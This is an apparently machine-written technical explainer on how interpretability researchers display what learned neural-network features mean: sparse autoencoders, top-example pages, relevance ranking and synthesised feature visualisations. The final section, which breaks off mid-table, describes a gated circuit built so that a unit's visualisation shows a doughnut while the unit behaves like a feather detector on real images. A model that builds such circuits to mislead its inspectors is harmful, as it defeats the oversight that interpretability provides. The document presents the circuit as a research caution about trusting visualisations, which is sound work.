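# Showing what a learned feature means: example-based visualisation, its errors, and how abstractness is graded

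## Learned features and the pictures that explain them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A training process sets those numbers automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them means. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they mean. One of its standard methods is to explain by example. A researcher picks one unit of the network's internal activity, finds the images or passages of text that make it most active, and names what those examples share.

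Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all the passages that most strongly activated one unit referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. How far a reader can trust such a name depends on what a feature is and what examples can show about it.

### Layers, neurons and directions

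A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many image models cut a picture into small squares, called patches. The network then processes the input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation. The whole list is the layer's activity (many papers call it "the activations").

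A list of numbers can also serve as coordinates. A layer of three neurons defines a three-dimensional space, and each input corresponds to a point in it. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. A feature is a neuron or a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. To get its activation, they multiply each neuron's activation by the matching weight and add up the results, which is called taking the dot product.

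Suppose a feature in this three-neuron layer has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). One sentence produces the activity (2, 1, 1), so the feature's activation is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A second sentence produces (1, 4, −0.5), which gives 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. The second sentence activates the middle neuron much more strongly, but that neuron has zero weight in the direction, so it adds nothing to the feature's activation. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Real layers are far wider. In Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, each layer passes a list of 3,584 numbers to the next.

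### Why single neurons mislead

Neurons are convenient to study because they are already part of the network, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share and found none, since images computed to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are not unusual. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an older count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6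 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Neither neuron represents a single colour. The first has a value of 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, and the second is positive for green and negative for blue.

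The colours can still be recovered by reading along the three directions. A pure red input scores 1 along the red direction and −1/2 along green and blue, and a rule that replaces negative scores with zero leaves only red. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and show that it fails when all three features are equally active, because the arrows cancel and the result is identical to no input. Sharing therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

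A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to hold them and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons also appear in small models with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. For someone who only wants to interpret the network, the advice is much the same whatever the cause, which is to look for good directions rather than expect neurons to line up with concepts.

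### Sparse autoencoders

The hard part is finding the directions, since there are infinitely many to choose from. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. It has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is. Writing $x$ for the layer's activity, the activation of feature $i$ is

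$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. With an offset of −0.5, the two sentences in the earlier example would score 1.5 and 0, so the weak response disappears. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the active features, each with its own output direction $d_i$, plus a constant $c$:

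$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large sample of activity:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of the output direction $d_i$ because otherwise the autoencoder could keep the penalty close to zero by making every activation tiny and every output direction enormous.

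Each feature thus has two directions, one for reading and one for writing. The encoder's $w_i$ determines which inputs activate the feature. The decoder's $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activity. Researchers also add $d_i$ when steering, which means changing a feature's activation by hand to see what the model does. Training only loosely links the two directions, which is one reason a feature's examples can be a poor guide to its effects.

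In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated over ten million tokens.

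Still, the features were easier to interpret than neurons. The team had a language model explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

The same formulas work for images, with patches in place of tokens. However, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, neither of which guarantees a concept that a person would recognise. Someone still has to look at each feature and decide what, if anything, it represents.

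### Three ways to show a feature

The simplest way to see what a learned feature means is to run a large body of real images or text (the probe corpus) through the model and display the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. For text, researchers usually shade each token by how strongly the feature activates on it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to be about mathematics, while one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to be about spelling mistakes. In both cases the reader has to infer what the words have in common, and in the second it has nothing to do with their meaning.

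Researchers can also illustrate a feature in an image model with a synthesised image, often called a feature visualisation. A program starts from an arbitrary picture and changes its pixels step by step to make the feature's activation as high as possible. The results tend to look strange, but Olah and colleagues valued them because everything in such an image is there to activate the unit, whereas a photograph of a dog also contains things like grass and a collar. They wanted real photographs as well, to see how the unit behaves on ordinary inputs and whether a second, unrelated kind of input activates it.

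The third form is a label, a short written description. A small autoencoder can have 16,384 features and a larger one hundreds of thousands, too many for people to label, so language models read the examples and write the labels. On Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each of many thousands of features, one feature in the small model Gemma-2-2B has the label "the name 'Robert' mentioned in various contexts throughout the document", written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

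A newer technique explains activations without using individual features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Most work on examples and their meaning is still about sparse autoencoder features, with their examples and labels.

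### What a picture can be evidence for

Someone who sees twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge as examples of a feature may draw three separate conclusions: that such passages activate the feature, that the feature is where the model represents the concept of the bridge, and that the feature makes the model talk about the bridge. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, written for the general public, combines the first two when it describes a feature as a detector that "lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept".

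Top examples are direct evidence only of what activates the feature, and they cover only its strongest responses in one corpus. The bridge feature also responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to test the converse, whether text about the bridge reliably activates the feature, but they confirmed that the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article activated it strongly in several languages.

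Working out what a feature represents from what activates it means ruling out rival descriptions, which usually takes inputs made for the purpose. Templeton and colleagues did this well with a feature they first noticed on a Python program containing the misspelt variable "rihgt". The feature also activated on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on "rihgt" in an ordinary English sentence, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. It did activate on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though not necessarily every kind.

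None of that showed what the feature does, as they acknowledged, so they steered it. When they raised its activation to three times the normal maximum on a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they made its activation strongly negative on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. These effects agree with both the examples and the interpretation.

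The tokens that activate a feature often don't show how it affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens that its output direction favours, and checked whether amplifying the feature made those tokens more likely. One feature in Gemma-2 activates on the word "primary", and its output direction favours the same word. Amplifying it slightly had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another feature made the model write fluent sentences about hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most were hair words.

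Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma-2 and rarely found one that both mirrors its input and pushes the model towards particular words. Features that mirror their input were common in the early layers, and features that push particular words were common in the last third. The test of effect used one neutral prompt and measured only the next token, so a low score does not prove that a feature has no effect. The results do show that a coherent set of examples does not guarantee a matching effect on the output.

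Ranking features by how closely they correlate with a behaviour has a similar problem. In one task in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the model's activity much less.

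Steering also has a limitation, because it can change a model's behaviour without showing what the feature represents. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that reliably makes a model stop and reconsider its reasoning when a researcher turns it up. The feature may represent the detection of uncertainty, or it may only make the word "Wait" more likely, after which the model continues as text beginning with "Wait" usually does.

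### A name and a doubt

Lin and colleagues describe two features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 608 responds to the name "Robert", and feature 13603 responds to expressions of uncertainty. When they traced which earlier tokens influence each activation, they found that almost all the influence on feature 608 came from a single token, while the influence on feature 13603 was spread over much of the passage.

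A page of top examples is nearly enough to explain feature 608, because the pattern is a string of letters that the reader can see. Uncertainty is harder to identify this way. Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for "expressions of uncertainty or conjecture", which concerns a different model component, includes snippets containing "it's also possible that", "it's conceivable that" and "one could speculate", as well as the start of a Python script that expresses no doubt. A unit that responded to a few dozen stock phrases would produce such a page, as would one that responded whenever a writer was unsure. The two units would respond differently to a passage that conveys doubt without any of the usual words, or to a grammar lesson about the word "might", but a page of top examples may not contain either.

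## How real examples are chosen and displayed

Whether a feature's page includes the revealing cases depends on choices that readers rarely see. Researchers decide which inputs to run, how to turn many activations into one ranking, how much of each input to print and, for a paper, which features to show.

### From a corpus to a ranked list

Researchers start by recording the feature's activation on every token or patch of the probe corpus, so the displayed examples can come only from that corpus. Templeton and colleagues used two public text collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, which contain none of the "Human" and "Assistant" conversations that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude. They warned that the examples might not clearly show features that matter mainly in chat.

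The examples for one such feature come from interviews, scripts and game dialogue. The feature was also active on many different chats with Claude, and when the team set it to minus two times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a person. The team suspects that the feature helps to represent the model's assistant persona, a role that would be hard to infer from the dialogue alone. The pictures on the feature pages call for even more caution because the team chose them by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They show that a feature can respond to such images, but not which images it responds to most.

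The size of the corpus matters too, because many features are rarely active. Among the 4,096 features that Anthropic studied most closely in 2023, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million. A corpus of that size would contain fewer than 100 activating examples for each of the 292.

The next step is pooling, which reduces all the activations on one input to a single number. Take two images, each cut into four patches:

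| Image | Patch activations | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Image A ranks above image B by maximum activation but below it by mean activation. If the feature responds to dog ears, A might be a photograph with one clear ear and B a picture full of vaguely ear-like shapes. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) chose the maximum for *SUMMIT*, a tool for exploring image classifiers, because averaging can dilute a strong response in one place. They noted that adding up the activations might instead indicate how many places in the image contain a dog ear.

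Summing activations also causes a problem when a unit can take negative values, as many raw neurons can. Activations of 9, −4, −3 and −2 add up to zero, so an image with one very strong response would rank below an image with four weak positive ones. Replacing negative values with zero before adding avoids this. If images are ranked by their maximum activation instead, the part of the image responsible may be tiny and hard to find.

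The same choice arises with text. Suppose the "Robert" feature has an activation of 9 on one token of a 100-token passage and zero on the rest. The passage scores 9 by maximum but only 0.09 by mean, so ranking by mean would favour passages that repeat the name, such as lists of people called Robert. Ranking by mean works better for a feature that stays moderately active through a whole passage. Either ranking can be useful, but readers need to know which one was used to tell whether the examples have the highest peak activation or the highest average.

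After sorting, researchers usually need to remove duplicates, because text collections contain repeated passages. In its larger autoencoders, Anthropic found a chain of features that seemed to have memorised part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a standard phrase in software licences. The top twenty examples for one of these features could easily be twenty copies of the same licence. Removing the copies allows more varied examples, but the replacements rank lower and may make a feature tied to one fixed text look more general than it is.

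Finally, examples must be cropped to fit on the page. The Golden Gate Bridge snippets that Templeton and colleagues printed are about a hundred characters long, and one begins mid-word: "e across the country in San Francisco, the Golden Gate bridge". That length is enough for a feature that responds to the name of a bridge. It may be too short for a feature like the one for uncertainty, whose activation depends on much of the passage, because the crop can remove the words that caused the activation.

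### Marking the active part

In Anthropic's browsers, the shading on each token runs from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. The pattern can look odd for reasons unrelated to meaning. For example, the models often split an Arabic letter into two tokens, and a feature for Arabic script in the 2023 study was typically active only on the last token of each split letter. A reader might mistake the gaps for failures of the feature, but another feature was active on the first halves.

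The 2023 browser also used underlines to show how a feature affected the model's predictions. The researchers removed the feature's contribution throughout a passage and checked how the predicted probability of each token changed. A blue underline marks a token that became less likely without the feature, and a red one marks a token that became more likely. Since the model predicts the next token, the shading and the underline often fall on neighbouring tokens.

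Shading and the effect of removing a feature can together explain an example that looks like a mistake. A feature for DNA sequences was active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before any DNA letters had appeared. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, so the feature was evidently useful there. With shading alone, a reader would probably have taken the activation on punctuation for an error.

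In images, the equivalent of shading is a heatmap, which colours each patch of the picture according to its activation. Without one, it can be very hard to tell what the examples have in common. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, point out that concepts in large images generally correspond to local patterns such as a colour, texture or shape, which displaying the whole image doesn't single out. One of their concepts was "yellow-colored head", but someone looking at whole photographs of yellow-headed birds could just as well conclude that it was a species, a pose or a kind of background.

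A heatmap shows which region of an image mattered to a model, but not which property of that region. In one image classifier, the heatmap for the prediction "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker, highlights the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe. It doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered. Comparing many examples cropped to their highlighted regions helps identify the property. For one unit in that network, the crops were all red, and for another they all showed dark eyes, including those of some cats and dogs.

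Parekh and colleagues use an image generator to redraw the same picture with a concept made stronger or weaker, so that a viewer can see what changes. Their method needs a specially trained network to link the concepts to the generator, so researchers can't apply it directly to the features of an existing autoencoder.

### What a full feature page contains

Anthropic's 2023 browser covered every feature from 90 autoencoders and included most of the parts that a detailed feature page can have. For each feature, it showed the top examples, samples of weaker activations, a histogram and the words that the feature makes more likely.

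The samples of weaker activations are included because a unit can look consistent at its strongest activations but respond to something else at lower ones. For their evaluation, the researchers divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum into 11 equal bands and sampled evenly from them. Weak activations are far more common, so a random sample would consist mostly of them and miss the middle of the range. Templeton and colleagues used similar bands in 2024.

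Examples from lower activation bands can suggest a different meaning for a feature than its strongest examples do. Researchers called one feature "transit infrastructure" because its strongest examples concern trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Its weak activations include assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The underlying idea may be closer to passing through something than to transport, though an imperfect autoencoder could also produce stray weak activations like these.

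A histogram shows how often each level of activation occurs. It is especially useful when researchers can colour the bars by whether the input belongs to the supposed category, which is easy for Arabic because a program can recognise the script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% above an activation of 5, so a top example is almost certain to be Arabic, but a very weak activation usually isn't.

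Counting tokens can make weak activations look more important than they are. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.5 on 900 tokens and 6 on another 100. The strong activations are on 10% of the tokens but make up 600 of the 1,050 total, or 57%. For this reason, Anthropic also plotted a version of the histogram weighted by activation, and most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

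The list of output words comes from the feature's output direction $d_i$ and not from any examples. In simplified form, the score for a token $t$ is

$$\ell_{i,t} = d_i \cdot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the direction that raises the model's score for that token. The browser lists the tokens with the highest scores. For the DNA feature these were fragments such as AGT and GCC, which agrees well with the examples. Since the autoencoder's training never uses the model's output, the agreement is independent support for the interpretation.

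The list can still overstate a feature's influence. The scores may be too small to matter, or the feature may be active only where other features make the listed tokens very unlikely. Anthropic ruled this out by removing features and checking the predictions, but its model had a single layer, so each feature acted almost directly on the output. In a deep model, later layers can transform the feature's signal before it reaches the output. The list is least informative for features in early layers, which Arad and colleagues found rarely push the model towards particular words.

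Even a page with all these parts starts from the places where the feature is active, so it is a poor guide to what the feature misses. Anthropic's second browser instead showed every feature active on each token of 25 texts. The researchers had noticed that the main Arabic feature was inactive on five instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article. A second Arabic feature was active on exactly those five. A reader who saw only the first feature's top examples would have no reason to suspect that a second feature was active where the first was not.

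For open models, researchers can now look up features on Neuronpedia. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Neuronpedia's written explanations for about 65,000 features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, or about 1.7 million in total. The paper's tool links each explanation to the feature's page on the site.

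With that many pages, most people will find a feature by searching. Neuronpedia's search turns the query and the labels into vectors and compares their directions. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", features about Fox News came up in layer after layer. A feature with a bad label may be practically impossible to find this way, even if its examples are clear.

### Ranking by relevance instead of activation

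A feature can be highly active on an input without affecting the model's output. Relevance Maximization (RelMax), a method developed for image classifiers, therefore ranks examples by how much the feature contributed to the output.

The calculation starts from the model's score for one class, such as "dog", and passes that score back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

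$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what the lower unit $i$ added to unit $j$'s input, and $z_j$ is unit $j$'s total input. The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of the shares it receives.

Suppose two features have activations $a$ and $b$, and a unit computes the score for "dog" as ReLU$(a - b)$. On one image $a$ is 9 and $b$ is 10, so the score is zero and there is no relevance to distribute. On another image $a$ is 6 and $b$ is 1, which gives a score of 5. The first feature receives a relevance of 6/5 × 5 = 6 and the second receives −1/5 × 5 = −1, which sum to the score. For the first feature, the second image therefore ranks higher by relevance, even though the first ranks higher by activation.

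The same procedure can produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the result through one chosen unit, by blocking every path that doesn't pass through that unit. The calculation starts from a class, so a single feature can have a different set of examples for each class.

RelMax has been used to investigate a classifier that seemed to be using a watermark to recognise pictures of safes. The images that most activated the units involved suggested that they responded to white strokes. The most relevant images showed that the model was using these units to detect lettering. For one unit, the classes with the most relevant examples included "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", and these classes all contained photographs with similar watermarks. The same unit helped the model recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it would also have removed some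 legitimate uses.

Relevance can also separate features that look like duplicates. Several units in the classifier responded to some kind of button and were active on similar parts of an image. On a picture of a remote control, units for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", while a unit for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

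The case for relevance depends on how weakly a feature's activation is related to its effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues measured this on two prompts by switching features off. The correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.12, while an estimate of each feature's contribution to the output had a correlation of about 0.81 with that effect. But these figures compare many features on the same prompt, whereas a page of top examples compares many inputs for the same feature. Within one feature, stronger activations may well have stronger effects. Anthropic had a good argument for this in its one-layer model, where effects on the output scores are close to linear, but conceded that the argument isn't conclusive for larger models.

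RelMax also has a drawback, because it drops inputs on which the feature is active but the model does not use it, and those may be the cases that would correct a wrong interpretation. There is also little evidence so far that it gives people better examples. In a test with human viewers, people did better with RelMax examples and heatmaps together than with several kinds of heatmap alone, but no group saw examples ranked by activation. Activation is still the right ranking for finding out what activates a feature, while relevance is better suited to finding out what the model uses the feature for.

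### Which features appear in a paper

No paper can print pages for millions of features, so researchers have to choose which ones to show. Anthropic's 2023 study examined features for Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text), which the researchers said were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". A simple program can recognise each of these categories, so researchers can check the features on millions of tokens. Nobody has a comparable program for text about fantasy games. Templeton and colleagues also said that their four opening features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, were not meant to be representative.

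The objection to figures like these is that a large enough collection of features will always contain some clear ones. If only one feature in a thousand were clear, an autoencoder with 34 million features would still have 34,000 clear ones to show. The examples shown for each feature are often selected too. The published snippets for the bridge feature, for instance, are five "representative examples" from its top twenty.

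Anthropic defends its detailed cases as an "existence proof" that an autoencoder can find a specific, meaningful feature that no single neuron matches. One well-tested case seems enough to show this, even if it is hand-picked, and testing it carefully is more useful than glancing at a hundred others. But a hand-picked case can't support claims about the typical feature, which need a random sample.

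Anthropic had an annotator score 412 activation bands from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale ran up to 14, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about the neuron.

That is a large difference, but the annotator was one of the paper's own authors, and the sample left out the 168 dead features and the 292 very rare ones, which together make up about 11% of the autoencoder's features. The researchers had the impression that almost none of the very rare ones made sense. The result therefore describes the typical feature among those active reasonably often. Readers could check for themselves by sorting the browser at random, which is a better safeguard than any selection by the authors. Features also did better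 than neurons in Templeton and colleagues' random samples from the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet.

Yan and colleagues suggest starting from a list of concepts and retrieving the features that match, rather than trying to show every feature, because many features are polysemantic or of low quality. One of their lists has 1,448 everyday concepts, such as "panda" and "breadsticks", in 53 categories. This approach is practical for someone with a particular question, but it finds only concepts that are on the list. They also acknowledge that its reliability depends heavily on the automatic labels.

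Choosing features by their importance to the model can reveal ones that a person picking attractive features by hand could easily miss. Hohman and colleagues counted how often each unit was among the most active in its layer for each class of image, then combined these counts with a measure of how strongly units influence one another. For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the resulting diagram included a unit for hands holding fish. The classifier was accurate on tench, but it had learned to rely partly on the people in the photographs.

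A feature that is important for rebuilding a layer's activity may matter very little for the model's task. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On one set of images, amplifying every active feature raised classification accuracy from 63.96% to 68.08%. Amplifying features selected with the help of similar images and their correct labels raised it to 85.40%. They take the difference as a sign of how much selecting the right features matters. But using the same labelled images without an autoencoder gave 84.12%, so most of the gain probably came from the labels.

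A more direct measure is a feature's share of the score for a class. The *LENS Project*, a website by Fel, Picard, Béthune and colleagues, uses this measure to list the ten most important concepts for each of the 1,000 classes that an image classifier recognises. A concept listed at 30% supplies 30% of the total class score across the images that the model assigns to that class. For "espresso", the list includes black coffee, foam and latte art, but also the handle of the cup, which the site describes as a bias. Visitors first see a synthesised image of each concept and have to click on it to see crops of real photographs.

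## Synthesised images of a feature and how they can be faked

Researchers usually make synthesised images, such as those on the LENS site, by activation maximisation. The results depend on how they set up the search for an image, not on which photographs are in a probe corpus. Someone who can alter the network can choose what the image will show.

### Climbing from noise

The search starts from random noise. The program runs the noise through the network, reads off the feature's activation and computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the activation of making each pixel slightly brighter. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process with the new image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

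$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\eta$ is the step size. Training a network uses much the same calculation to adjust its weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a feature's activation is twice the first pixel minus the second. The gradient is then (2, −1). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (0.7, 0.4), which raises the activation from 0.5 to 1.0. In a real network the gradient changes at every step, and the search stops at a local peak, which may not be the highest one.

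A single synthesised image can also give a narrow view of a feature. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe a neuron whose synthesised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then synthesised several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. Real examples supported this, including a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. However, rewarding variety can also make unrelated details appear, including eyes.

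### Keeping the image readable

Without further restrictions, the search usually produces noise full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the feature very strongly. Researchers only partly understand why. Many image networks contain layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, and these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

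Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural:

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \; \big[ f(x) - \lambda R(x) \big]$$

$R(x)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty discourages speckle, but also real edges. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values to visualise sparse autoencoder features.

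Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that patterns that work only at exact pixel positions lose their effect. Researchers can also restrict the search to the output of a trained image generator. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator.

*Feature Visualization* also switched from adjusting an image's pixels to adjusting the waves that add up to the image, a method called Fourier parameterisation. The waves range from gradual changes in brightness to very fine stripes. Each has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. The program amplifies the coarse waves so that broad shapes form more easily, but fine patterns can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing towards them.

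In larger and newer networks they did appear. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured the waves in images synthesised for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as patches. Fine waves were much stronger than in photographs. Their method, MACO, sets the magnitude of every wave to its average across a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

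$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $r$ stands for the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ for the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. MACO fixes the magnitudes because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. A MACO image can't contain more fine detail than an average photograph, however strongly that detail would activate the feature.

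A more natural image often activates the unit less. MACO crops the image at random and adds noise during the search. When Fel and colleagues removed both steps, the average class score in one model rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less realistic.

An online experiment with 174 participants tested whether the images help people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with a different part covered in each, and had to choose the copy that would activate a given unit more strongly. People who had seen MACO images of the unit did significantly better than people who had seen images from the older Fourier method. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no synthesised images. This is a fairly demanding test, because participants had to predict how the network would respond. However, all the units came from the output layer, where each unit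 stands for a known class, so the result is only weak evidence about features whose meaning is unknown.

### Matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. The references for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for a unit inside the network are the image crops that activate it most.

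To compare two distributions, the program matches activations by rank. Suppose one channel (a unit applied at every position in the image) has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions in the synthesised image, and 2, 0 and 5 in a reference. Matched from largest to smallest, the targets for 9, 3 and 1 are 5, 2 and 0. The error is the average squared difference, (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6, and the search changes the image to reduce it. An image covered in dog eyes would have a large error, because an eye channel would be strongly active in far more places than in a photograph of a dog.

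For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it calculates layer by layer, much as RelMax does. If a unit responds to animal faces, this helps keep the grass that often surrounds them out of the image.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. In one test, a ResNet-50 image classifier assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. When CLIP classified the same images, it was right on 66.6% of VITAL's and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs.

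Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 participants to rate how well an image fitted a class name and how well an image for an inner unit matched the real crops that activate that unit most. Participants also described a class image in their own words. VITAL received far more scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 than the other methods on both rating tasks. Descriptions of its images were also closer to the correct class name, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

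The ratings for inner units are weaker evidence than they look, because participants compared each image with the same kind of real crops that VITAL tries to match. A high rating mainly shows that the matching worked. The matching also makes VITAL's images dependent on the top examples, so if those examples suggest the wrong meaning, the synthesised image probably will too.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the aim should be a sample of images rather than one optimal image. They start from the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, and make each image more likely according to its activation $s(x)$:

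$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 3. With $\beta = 2$, the shares become about 16%, 12% and 72%, so the strongest images dominate but weaker ones remain in the sample. Zhou and colleagues prove that no distribution with the same average activation is closer to natural images than this one, by a standard measure of distance. They need a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw the samples, so it is again hard to separate the generator's contribution from the network's.

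### The fooling circuit

All these methods assume that an image found by the search shows how the feature behaves on ordinary images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks for which this assumption is false.

They began with InceptionV1 and a unit F that responds to feathers. They wanted a new unit A that would respond to photographs exactly as F does, but whose synthesised image would show a doughnut. The circuit needs a doughnut unit D and a detector E, a small separate network that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthesised one. Two intermediate units, B and C, act as gates:

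$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of D or F. With $k = 100$, the circuit might behave as follows:

| Input | E | D (doughnut) | F (feather) | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
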